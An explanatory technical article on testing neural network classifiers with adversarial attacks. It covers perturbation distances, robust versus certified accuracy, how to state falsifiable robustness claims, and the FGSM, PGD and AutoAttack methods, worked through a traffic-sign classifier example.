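# Testing neural network robustness with adversarial attacks: methods, budgets and what a pass can establish

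## What an attack-based test measures

An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that makes a machine learning model give a wrong output. Testers run such attacks mostly on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights fitted to example data. The usual target is a classifier, which takes an input such as a photograph, computes a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes successful attacks on spam filters as early as 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) later showed that hardly visible changes could make image classifiers mislabel pictures, and introduced the name "adversarial examples" for the altered pictures.

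The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every colour value in the picture up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. They took the direction of each move from the network's gradient, which measures how the network's error rises or falls as each input value changes. The picture looks the same to a person, but the network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (reported in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

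An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within an allowed set of changes, so that the model gives a wrong output. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from a European standards body, defines the term more loosely to cover any carefully crafted input that misleads a model. A test needs the allowed set because without it an attacker could repaint a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

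### Distances and the perturbation limit

Researchers usually describe the allowed set by a distance between the original input and the changed one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value in the input.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
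- ℓ0 is the number of places that differ, which for images means the number of altered pixels.

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a traffic sign classifier takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so an image has 3,072 values. Two simple changes to such an image rank very differently under the three distances.

| Change to the image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
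|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 4/255, a faint haze | 0.016 | 0.87 | 1,024 pixels |
| A patch of 4 by 4 pixels goes from black to white, a small sticker | 1 | 6.9 | 16 pixels |

The perturbation limit, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. With ε = 4/255 under ℓ∞, the attacker may add a faint haze across the whole image but not a small, high-contrast sticker. A limit of 20 pixels under ℓ0 allows the sticker but not the haze. A value of ε is therefore meaningful only when the distance is given, and a model that does well under one distance may still be vulnerable to other kinds of change. Vassilev and colleagues describe a real sticker attack, in which black and white stickers on road signs fooled a classifier. None of the three distances closely tracks what people see as similar, and Carlini and Wagner call none of them a perfect measure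 of it.

### From clean accuracy to robust accuracy

Suppose the tester has 1,000 labelled images of signs and the classifier labels 950 of them correctly. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that it gets right, is 95%. Robust accuracy is a stricter quantity. Write f for the classifier, x for a test input with the correct label y, and S(x) for the set of all valid images within distance ε of x, including x itself. Then:

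robust accuracy = the share of test inputs x for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)

A single bad x′ anywhere in S(x) is enough to disqualify x.

The tester runs an attack with ε = 4/255 under ℓ∞ on the 950 of the 1,000 images that the classifier got right, and finds adversarial examples for 190 of them. The attack success rate is 190 out of 950, or 20%. The measured robust accuracy is 760 out of 1,000, or 76%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% gives 80%, which overstates robust accuracy because it leaves out the 50 images that the classifier got wrong without an attack.

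Some tests estimate each input's adversarial distance instead of using a fixed ε. This distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the model err on the input. An input counts as robust at ε exactly when its adversarial distance is greater than ε.

Papers do not use these terms consistently. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses "adversarial accuracy" for robust accuracy and "minimum adversarial distortion" for adversarial distance. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "robust accuracy" for a different measure, the share of inputs that a proof covers. Anyone reading a robustness figure in a supplier's file should first find out which of these measures it is.

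### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

The 76% is a result about one attack, and the true robust accuracy of the sign classifier can only be the same or lower. The argument takes three lines:

1. An attack on x tries a finite selection of inputs T(x), and T(x) lies inside S(x).
2. Every error in T(x) is an error in S(x), but S(x) may hold errors outside T(x).
3. So the inputs that survive the attack include all the robust ones and perhaps others, and the nearest error found is at least as far away as the nearest error that exists.

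An attack tries only a tiny fraction of the images within its budget. At ε = 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a sign image can take up to nine levels in an 8-bit file, which allows about 10^2931 different images, too many for any computer to check. A good attack does far better than this count suggests because it follows the gradient towards the changes that most increase the model's error. But the gradient is only a local guide and can lead the search past an adversarial example. Similarly, the smallest adversarial change an attack finds may not be the smallest that exists. Szegedy and colleagues noted that finding the exact minimum is hard in general, and they settled for an approximation.

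How well an attack can find adversarial examples depends on its access to the model. A white-box attack has full access to the model's internals, so it can compute gradients directly. A black-box attack has access only to the outputs, either the scores or just the final label, so it must query the model repeatedly or build adversarial examples on a substitute model, which may not transfer to the target. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner argue that assuming full access is also realistic, since an attacker with black-box access can train a substitute. Both kinds of attack give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the white-box bound should normally be tighter.

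A successful attack produces an input that anyone with the same model can check, without trusting the attack or knowing how it worked, by measuring the input's distance from the original, running it and reading the wrong label. The tester does need to store the exact values, because rounding them to an image file can undo a very small change. A failed attack shows only that this search, with these settings, found nothing. It doesn't show whether such an input exists. In the ETSI report, a passed test case likewise means that the test detected no vulnerability.

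Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks with that defence, which showed that the 0.5% rate reflected the limits of the older attacks.

### The bound from the other side

*Security Matters* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to prove that there is none. For some networks, a program called a verifier can prove this. It computes a set that contains every output the network could produce over S(x). If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in that set, no allowed change can cause an error. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which such a proof succeeds, and it is a lower bound on robust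 accuracy.

The enclosure is usually larger than the true set of outputs, because exact answers take a lot of computation. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, the exact problem is NP-hard, so the computation needed can grow very rapidly with network size. If the enclosure is loose, the verifier fails to certify inputs that are robust, so a low certified accuracy may reflect a weak proof method as much as a weak model. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification*, certified accuracy can also drop simply because the verifier differs from the one used in training.

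If a verifier certifies 520 of the 1,000 sign images, the true robust accuracy lies between 52% and 76%. Another 240 images survived the attack but lack a proof, and neither method as it stands can determine whether they are robust.

Robust accuracy has been computed exactly for some small networks. Tjeng and colleagues used an exact verifier on four classifiers of handwritten digits, which shared the same small design and were each trained to resist changes up to their own ε under ℓ∞. For every test image, the verifier produced either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example. They compared the exact results with those from projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack, and with the bounds from an earlier proof method. Their error rates, converted to accuracies, are as follows.

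| ε | Certified by the earlier method | Exact robust accuracy | Measured by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

At ε = 0.1, the attack's estimate of robust accuracy was nearly right, but at ε = 0.4 it was almost ten percentage points too high. That gap understates how often the attack failed, because the network already misread 26.13% of the digits without any alteration. Of the digits that the network read correctly but that an allowed change could make it misread, the attack missed more than four in ten, most often those whose adversarial distance was close to ε. These were tiny networks tested with one early attack, so the size of the gap does not carry over to a current test, but any error would still overstate robust accuracy.

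Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and better attacks lower it, closing part of the gap to the proven lower bound. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) corrected three weaknesses in first-order attacks and ran the improved attacks on models trained so that their robustness could be proven. Measured robust accuracy fell by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points. For one model it came within 0.46 points of the proven lower bound, close enough that the remaining uncertainty hardly matters. When no verifier can handle the model, the tester has only the upper bound and cannot tell how far it is from the true value.

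### Why random noise is no substitute

Adding random noise to the test images and counting the errors is simpler than running an attack, but it can miss errors that an attack finds. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two methods on two small digit classifiers. Adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel caused errors on 100% of the images, while random noise of size 0.1 caused none. With noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable, the classifiers still labelled about half the images correctly.

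Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of n input values. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight, because all the small contributions add up. Random moves have an expected effect of zero, and their typical effect grows only with the square root of n because the contributions mostly cancel. A sign image has 3,072 values, so the attacker's change shifts the score roughly 55 times as much as random noise of the same size. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a similar square-root law for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between the labels does not curve too much.

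Noise testing estimates what Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, call probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under random changes. They argue that many applications only need the risk of error to stay below some threshold. That seems right for rain or a noisy camera, if the random changes are a fair model of them. Noise testing also allows a statistical bound. If 3,000 independent random changes to an image cause no errors, the error probability is below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. An attack gives no such interval, because the inputs it tries are not a random sample. But even an error probability of one in a billion is no protection against someone who can use the model's gradient to search for errors. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which covers 229 models, training on adversarial examples generally improved resistance to random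 changes as well, while training aimed at random changes did not bring the same resistance to attacks.

### Where conformity assessment comes in

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the subject, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. Someone states a requirement, a test method produces evidence, and an assessor (the maker, a customer or an independent body) decides whether the evidence is enough. A conformity claim is a statement that a system meets such requirements, which an assessor can check. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, give the example of a water pipe, for which the standard sets the pressure it must withstand and a method for testing a sample. People who never saw the test will rely on the verdict, so two competent laboratories should reach the same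 one. This is fairly easy with the pipe, because the pump applies the full pressure each time. In an attack-based test, ε corresponds to the pressure, but the attack applies only the changes it finds. One laboratory might report 76% for the sign classifier and another, with a more thorough search at the same ε, 70%. Both would have measured honestly, but if the requirement lay between the two figures, the classifier would pass at one laboratory and fail at the other. ISO/IEC notes that a test procedure can control variables to make results more accurate or reliable, and the procedure for an attack-based test has to control the search.

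## Stating the claim, the attacker and the pass mark before testing

In the running example, the supplier of the sign classifier claims at least 60% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 under ℓ∞, against an attacker with full knowledge. Neither earlier result settles this claim, because 760 of the 1,000 images survived the attack but the verifier certified only 520. More attacks are needed, and the supplier and the tester should write down the terms before running them. Anyone who chose the terms after seeing the results could pick ones that produce the outcome they want. For instance, almost any decent classifier reaches 60% at a small enough ε.

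Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask that a robustness claim be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. To be falsifiable, the claim needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. A test can refute the claim only if it stays within that threat model. An adversarial example with a perturbation of 5/255 may be well worth reporting, but it does not refute a claim of robustness to perturbations of up to 4/255.

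| Element | Choice for the sign classifier |
|---|---|
| System | The released classifier, from 32 by 32 image to label, with any preprocessing |
| Attacker's goal | Any wrong label |
| Knowledge and access | Everything, including the weights and the design of any defence |
| Allowed changes | Up to 4/255 under ℓ∞, with all values between 0 and 1 |
| Test inputs | 1,000 labelled images, drawn at random before testing |
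| Metric | Robust accuracy over all 1,000 images; a refusal to answer is an error |
| Threshold | 60%, or 600 images |

The claim fails once attacks have found adversarial examples for 351 of the 950 images that the classifier reads correctly. The claim should also state whether the 60% refers to these 1,000 images or to road signs in general. A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way (at 95% confidence), which a claim about signs in general needs to take into account.

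### Where the system begins and ends

Most published attacks target a neural network on its own, but a product usually combines the network with other components. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, put a single preprocessing step in front of a classifier and found that the best query-based attacks became up to seven times less effective, because queries were spent on changes that made no difference after preprocessing. But Sitawarin and colleagues could work out the preprocessing step with a few hundred queries, and attacks that used this information were as effective as attacks on the network alone.

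The boundary can matter a great deal in tests of traffic sign recognition. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks, meant to stop a car from detecting a sign, on four commercial car models. They had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

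One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. To hide a sign, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign needs to fool the car only once. Suppose there are ten such moments and they are independent. An attack that hides the sign with 90% probability at each moment hides it from the car only 35% of the time. A fake sign that works with just 10% probability each time fools the car 65% of the time. So the car can be much safer than its network against hiding attacks and much less safe against fake signs. The claim in the example covers only the classifier, not a car that uses it.

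### What the attacker wants and may change

Some attackers need one particular wrong label, while others accept any. In malware detection, usually the only error that matters is a malicious program passing as harmless. An attacker who accepts any wrong label has more ways to succeed, so a claim of robustness against that attacker also covers one who needs a particular label. But the metric for that claim counts a 50 sign read as 60 the same as a stop sign read as a speed limit. If some confusions are far more dangerous than others, the supplier should name them and claim a separate figure for them.

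The choice of ε is harder to defend. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes too small to notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign, for example, can put a bag over it or knock it down. They also tested a well-known digit classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 under ℓ∞. Its robust accuracy was 0% against an attack that could alter the background freely but had to leave the digit readable. A line drawn across the image at a random angle fooled the classifier after a median of six queries.

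Carlini and colleagues concede that distance limits match real threats poorly, but they still find them useful. They argue that a model that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail on realistic attacks, although robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. On that reading, 4/255 under ℓ∞ makes sense as a minimum requirement, or as a worst-case check against disturbances that nobody foresaw. Passing at that limit gives no evidence about stickers, so a supplier worried about stickers needs a second claim with a different set of allowed changes.

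Who picks the starting image also matters. Robust accuracy is an average over randomly drawn images. If it is exactly 60%, an attacker given one random image has a 40% chance that an adversarial example exists for it. With five random images to choose from, the chance that at least one is vulnerable rises to 92%. An attacker who can choose any image may not need to change it, since the classifier already misclassifies 50 of the 1,000 images. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack and point out that defences which lower clean accuracy make it easier.

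### What the attacker knows

In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. They also distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge.

| Level | What the attacker has | How a tester imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | All four parts | Attacks the model directly |
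| Limited knowledge (grey-box) | The features, often the type of algorithm, and similar data | Trains a substitute model and transfers the attack |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | A rough idea of the task and features, and answers to queries | Queries the system, with or without a substitute |

A claim should list what the attacker knows, component by component if necessary, because the standard terms are imprecise. Even a "zero knowledge" attacker knows that an image classifier reads pixels, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that researchers have used the same words for slightly different threat models. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) does this component by component for a detector with several stages, with separate attackers who know the signatures, the static model, both or neither. The list should include the defences. Vassilev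 and colleagues count knowledge of them as part of white-box access, but not every supplier will.

A claim of robustness to white-box attackers also covers weaker attackers, because someone with full knowledge can do anything a less informed attacker can. If no allowed change fools the classifier, nobody can find one, whatever they know. A black-box claim does not cover white-box attackers, since a black-box attacker may fail for lack of information.

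This argument applies to true robust accuracy. A measured figure carries over to a weaker attacker only if the white-box search was at least as good as that attacker's, and sometimes it was not. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a model appears more robust against the stronger attacker, and they treat it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete.

Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the model can be too pessimistic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues this for network intrusion detection, where attackers don't have the model's gradients and outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query the system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, likewise cites plentiful evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics. A supplier who insists on white-box robustness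 in such a field may give up accuracy on clean inputs to defend against attacks that never happen.

Keeping a model secret is weak protection by itself. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), researchers without access to the model made signs that consistently fooled a commercial car on the road. For the sign classifier, it seems right to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, with a black-box figure as a useful extra. A black-box claim also needs a query limit, and a plain count may not be enough. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* points out that queries flagged as malicious are worse for an attacker than other queries, because they can get the attacker's account suspended.

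### If the tester does not know the defence

Suppliers sometimes want to keep the design of a defence from the tester, which limits what the test can show. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states that a test of a fixed change against a fixed defence cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defence.

An attack poorly suited to a model can make the model look more robust than it is, as an example from Biggio and Roli shows. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of worked on only 0.025% of the files. They credited the detector's nonlinear design, but their strategy was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio, Roli and their colleagues then built an attack that followed the gradient of the nonlinear model, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that detectors of this type were vulnerable.

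Under Kerckhoffs' principle, security engineers assume that the attacker knows how the system works and rely only on a small secret, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning, where they require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks and that an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify if the attacker knows their distribution, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. The preprocessing step that Sitawarin and colleagues recovered with a few hundred queries would also fail the second condition. If the supplier still withholds the design, the claim must be limited to attackers who do not know it.

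### When the system may refuse to answer

Many products can reject an input that looks suspicious. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives the usual definition of success for such a system. The system must label the original image correctly, and it must either reject or correctly label every changed version within ε. Rejecting the original counts as an error, because otherwise a system could score perfectly by rejecting everything. *Playing it Safe* (2019) also describes this loophole.

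This is a much easier standard than ordinary robust accuracy at the same ε. Tramèr proves that a system which meets it at ε can be turned into an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2. Suppose z is a changed image within ε/2 of the original x. If the system labels z, the new classifier keeps that label. If the system rejects z, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of z for an image the system accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always finds one, because x is in range and the system accepts x. Any image it finds is within ε of x, so its label is correct.

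The search is far too slow for practical use, but the result lets an assessor roughly convert a claim that allows rejection into one that doesn't. A claim of 60% at 8/255 with rejection amounts to 60% at 4/255 without it. Tramèr applied this conversion to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known, which is a good reason to doubt the original figures.

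Rejection can also cause problems, because a car that cannot read a sign may need its driver to take over. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, examined a digit classifier that scored 75.50% at ε = 0.4 with rejection allowed and rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images. However, a change of 0.02 or less was enough to make it reject 99.30% of the test images, so an attacker who only wanted to disable the system could have done so very easily.

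They remedy this by choosing a fraction α between 0 and 1. Rejecting an image changed by up to α × ε counts as an error, and rejecting one changed by more does not. With α = 1 this is ordinary robust accuracy, and with α = 0 it is Tramèr's definition. A supplier could choose α = 0.5 at ε = 4/255. The system would then have to read every image changed by up to 2/255 but could reject images changed by more. The sign claim uses α = 1.

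### Choosing the metric

Robust accuracy at a single ε suits a pass mark because it is one number with a fixed meaning, but it doesn't show how accuracy changes at other values of ε. A classifier that scores 62% at 4/255 and 10% at 5/255 can pass just as one that declines slowly does. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots accuracy against the size of the allowed change. Two such curves can cross, so the classifier with better clean accuracy can be worse under attack. It is sensible to set the pass mark at one ε and require the whole curve in the test file.

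Attack success rate is a poor pass mark because it can leave out images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. If the classifier gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong before the attack, a 40% limit on the other 950 would allow 380 more errors. Only 570 images, or 57%, would still be classified correctly, which is below the claim. Some papers count any change in the predicted label as a success, even if the original prediction was wrong. Success rates from different threat models are also not comparable, as *Physical AI* (2026) warns.

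A tester who runs several attacks should count an image as a failure if any of them succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on 100 images and another succeeds on a different 100, the classifier has failed on 200, although a table with one row per attack would show only 100 in each row.

The median adversarial distance is the ε at which the robust accuracy curve drops to 50%. It is useful for comparing two versions of a model, or when no particular ε stands out. It is too weak as a pass mark here, because a median above 4/255 guarantees only that half of the images are robust at 4/255, ten points short of the claim. It also gives little information about the most fragile images. Biggio and Roli similarly object that smallest-change figures guarantee robustness only against an average level of change.

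### Two bad claims and their repair

"The classifier withstands state-of-the-art adversarial attacks." This sentence gives no limit on the changes and no share of images, and the state of the art will soon be different. It is also about attacks, when the user needs to know about inputs. A testable version would be:

> The released classifier, including its preprocessing, has a robust accuracy of at least 60% against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 on the 1,000 test images fixed before testing. The attacker knows the training data, the weights and the design of every defence, and aims to cause any wrong label. A refusal to answer counts as an error.

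A rival supplier writes: "Our detector cuts attack success to 10% at ε = 8/255." The limit looks twice as strict as 4/255, but this supplier counts rejections as successes for the defence, which cancels the difference. There is no distance, no denominator and no word on whether the attacker knew about the detector. If the rival system also reads 950 of the 1,000 images correctly and the 10% refers to those, 855 images survive. The repaired claim might be:

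> For at least 85% of the 1,000 test images, the system correctly labels the original and every version within an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255, and either correctly labels or rejects every version within 8/255. The attacker knows how the detector works, including its threshold, and tries to cause any wrong label.

The rival's existing result does not support this version. The supplier has to test again, attacking the detector and the classifier together and counting every rejection within 2/255 as an error.

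## Running gradient attacks and the standard ensemble

Once the tester has written down the claim, they can start attacking the sign classifier. Under the claim, the attacker has the network's weights, so the usual first choice is a white-box attack that follows the gradient.

### One step along the gradient

A gradient attack needs a loss, L(x, y), a number that rises as the classifier does worse on an image x whose correct label is y. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss for every input value, which makes 3,072 slopes for a sign image. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes a single step:

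x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value moves up or down by the full ε. The attack then clips any value outside the valid range, such as a pixel brighter than white (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

A linear classifier with two inputs shows why this works. Its weights are w = (3, −1), so its score is s = 3x₁ − x₂, and it outputs label A when the score is positive and label B when it is negative. The input (0.4, 0.4) has a score of 0.8 and gets label A. If the attacker may change each input by at most ε, the best move is to lower x₁ by ε, which takes 3ε off the score, and to raise x₂ by ε, which takes off another ε. The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary between the labels is therefore:

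0.8 / (|3| + |−1|) = 0.8 / 4 = 0.2

One FGSM step with ε = 0.2 moves the input to (0.2, 0.6), where the score is exactly 0. Any larger step produces label B, and no change smaller than 0.2 can do so. A failed FGSM attack on a linear classifier therefore proves that the input is robust at that ε (leaving aside clipping, which can only help the defender).

The sign function matters because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately. If the attacker moved the inputs in proportion to their slopes, x₁ would fall by 0.2 but x₂ would rise by only 0.067, and the score would still be 0.13. Under ℓ2, moving in proportion to the slopes is the best choice. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Su and Zhu, 2020) gives that version of FGSM, which replaces the sign with the gradient divided by its length. The ℓ2 distance from (0.4, 0.4) to the boundary is 0.8/√10, or about 0.25.

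In a neural network the slopes change from place to place. FGSM takes the slopes at the original image and treats the loss as a straight line from there, a step that the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes as linearising the cost function. A single bend is enough to spoil the result. Suppose the score is now:

s = 3x₁ − x₂ + 20 · max(0, 0.15 − x₁)

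The added term, of a kind found in many neural networks, is zero at (0.4, 0.4), so the score and gradient there are unchanged. With ε = 0.3, FGSM again lowers x₁ and raises x₂, reaching (0.1, 0.7). The linear classifier would score −0.4 there and give the wrong label, but the added term contributes 1.0, so the score is 0.6 and the attack fails. An adversarial example does exist within the limit at (0.175, 0.7), where the score is −0.175, but FGSM's step went past it.

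Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that FGSM often works because many networks are close enough to linear over short distances. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. But Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the closest adversarial examples. The first attack on the sign classifier was a single FGSM step at ε = 4/255, which left 760 of the 1,000 images correctly classified.

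### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recomputes the slopes each time:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)))

α is the step size, usually smaller than ε, and P is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞, this is another clipping operation. With ε = 4/255, a colour value that starts at 100/255 must stay between 96/255 and 104/255, so if a step takes it to 105/255, the projection moves it back to 104/255. The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the limit.

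On the classifier with the bend, PGD with ε = 0.3 and a step size of 0.15 goes as follows.

| Move | Point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.40, 0.40) | 0.80 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.55) | 0.20 |
| 2 | (0.10, 0.70) | 0.60 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.70) | 0.05 |
| 4 | (0.10, 0.70) | 0.60 |

After the second move, the slope for x₁ has changed sign, so the third move raises x₁ again. It would also take x₂ to 0.85, but the projection returns it to 0.70. From then on the attack alternates between the same two points, so more steps would not help. With a step size of 0.1, however, the fourth move reaches (0.2, 0.7), where the score is −0.1 and the label is wrong.

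The same problem occurs in real networks on a larger scale. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes on four well-known defended models. The loss levelled off after a few steps, except at very small step sizes, which did not give better final results. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

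In the running example, the tester runs PGD with 20 steps on the sign classifier. The classifier still labels 652 images correctly, 108 fewer than under FGSM, so measured robust accuracy falls from 76% to 65.2%.

### Which loss to maximise

Most implementations of PGD use the cross-entropy loss, which is also the usual loss for training classifiers. Write z for the scores that the network gives to the labels, and p for the probabilities that it computes from them. Then:

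CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(Σ e^(z_j))

Maximising this loss lowers the probability of the correct label. This becomes difficult when the network is extremely confident, because each label's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by its own probability, or by p_y − 1 for the correct label, and all these factors approach zero as p_y approaches 1.

Suppose a classifier gives three labels scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first label is correct. Its probability is about 87%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every score by 100 keeps the scores in the same order for every image, so the classifier makes the same decisions and is exactly as robust as before. But the probabilities of the wrong labels are now about e^−200 and e^−400, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient and its sign are then zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged, and the tester sees a completed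 run that found no adversarial example.

Croce and Hein found a published model whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. PGD with cross-entropy barely reduced its accuracy, but when they divided the model's scores by a constant, the same attack worked far better.

A margin loss avoids the probabilities and compares the scores directly. The version from Carlini and Wagner is:

CW = −z_y + max z_i (over all wrong labels i)

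It is positive exactly when some wrong label has the highest score, so it measures what the attacker wants. Its size still depends on the scale of the scores, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme scale could in principle cause trouble here too. Their own loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

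For scores of 5, 3 and 1, this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and for 500, 300 and 100 it also gives −0.5. The formula needs at least three labels, so a tester cannot use it on a detector whose only labels are yes and no.

The choice of loss matters more than how the steps are taken. Croce and Hein ran several attacks with equal budgets on 43 models that were meant to resist ℓ∞ changes. The best version of PGD with a fixed step size left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the CW loss. Their improved version of PGD left 54.00% and 49.46%, and 48.53% with DLR. A better loss lowered the figure by four or five percentage points, while better steps lowered it by one or two. CW and DLR were close on average, but on single models CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. A test report that lists "PGD" without the loss omits one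 of the most important settings.

### Inside AutoAttack

A poorly chosen step size or loss can make a model look more robust than it is, and a supplier who wants a high score may have little reason to correct the choice. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with preset settings, so that testers don't have to make these choices.

| Attack | How it searches | Preset effort per image |
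|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradient steps towards any wrong label | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD with DLR, targeted | Gradient steps towards a chosen wrong label | 9 runs of 100 steps, one for each of 9 labels |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of any within ε | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square | Random changes, using only the output scores | 5,000 queries |

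APGD, or Auto-PGD, is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range in one move, and blends each move with the previous one so that the search keeps some of its momentum. At fixed checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size is halved in either of two cases:

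- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

After halving the step, the search returns to the best point so far. On the classifier with the bend, the search with a fixed step of 0.15 got stuck moving between two points, the better of which was (0.25, 0.70). Restarting from that point with the step halved to 0.075 leads straight to (0.175, 0.70), the adversarial example that FGSM missed. Large early steps explore the allowed set, and small later steps refine the best point found. In the comparison on 43 models, APGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32, and APGD did better still with the other two losses.

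The targeted runs aim for the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. An untargeted attack can keep raising the score of one wrong label without ever making it the model's prediction, even when it could have succeeded with another label. On the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models that Croce and Hein tried, the targeted version of APGD with DLR did better than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 cases, once by more than 12 points.

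Square is a black-box attack. It proposes a random change to a square region of the image and keeps the change only if the scores move in the attacker's favour. The search is slow, but a defence that ruins the gradient has no effect on it.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, which saves a lot of time on weak models. An image that survives all four has gone through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

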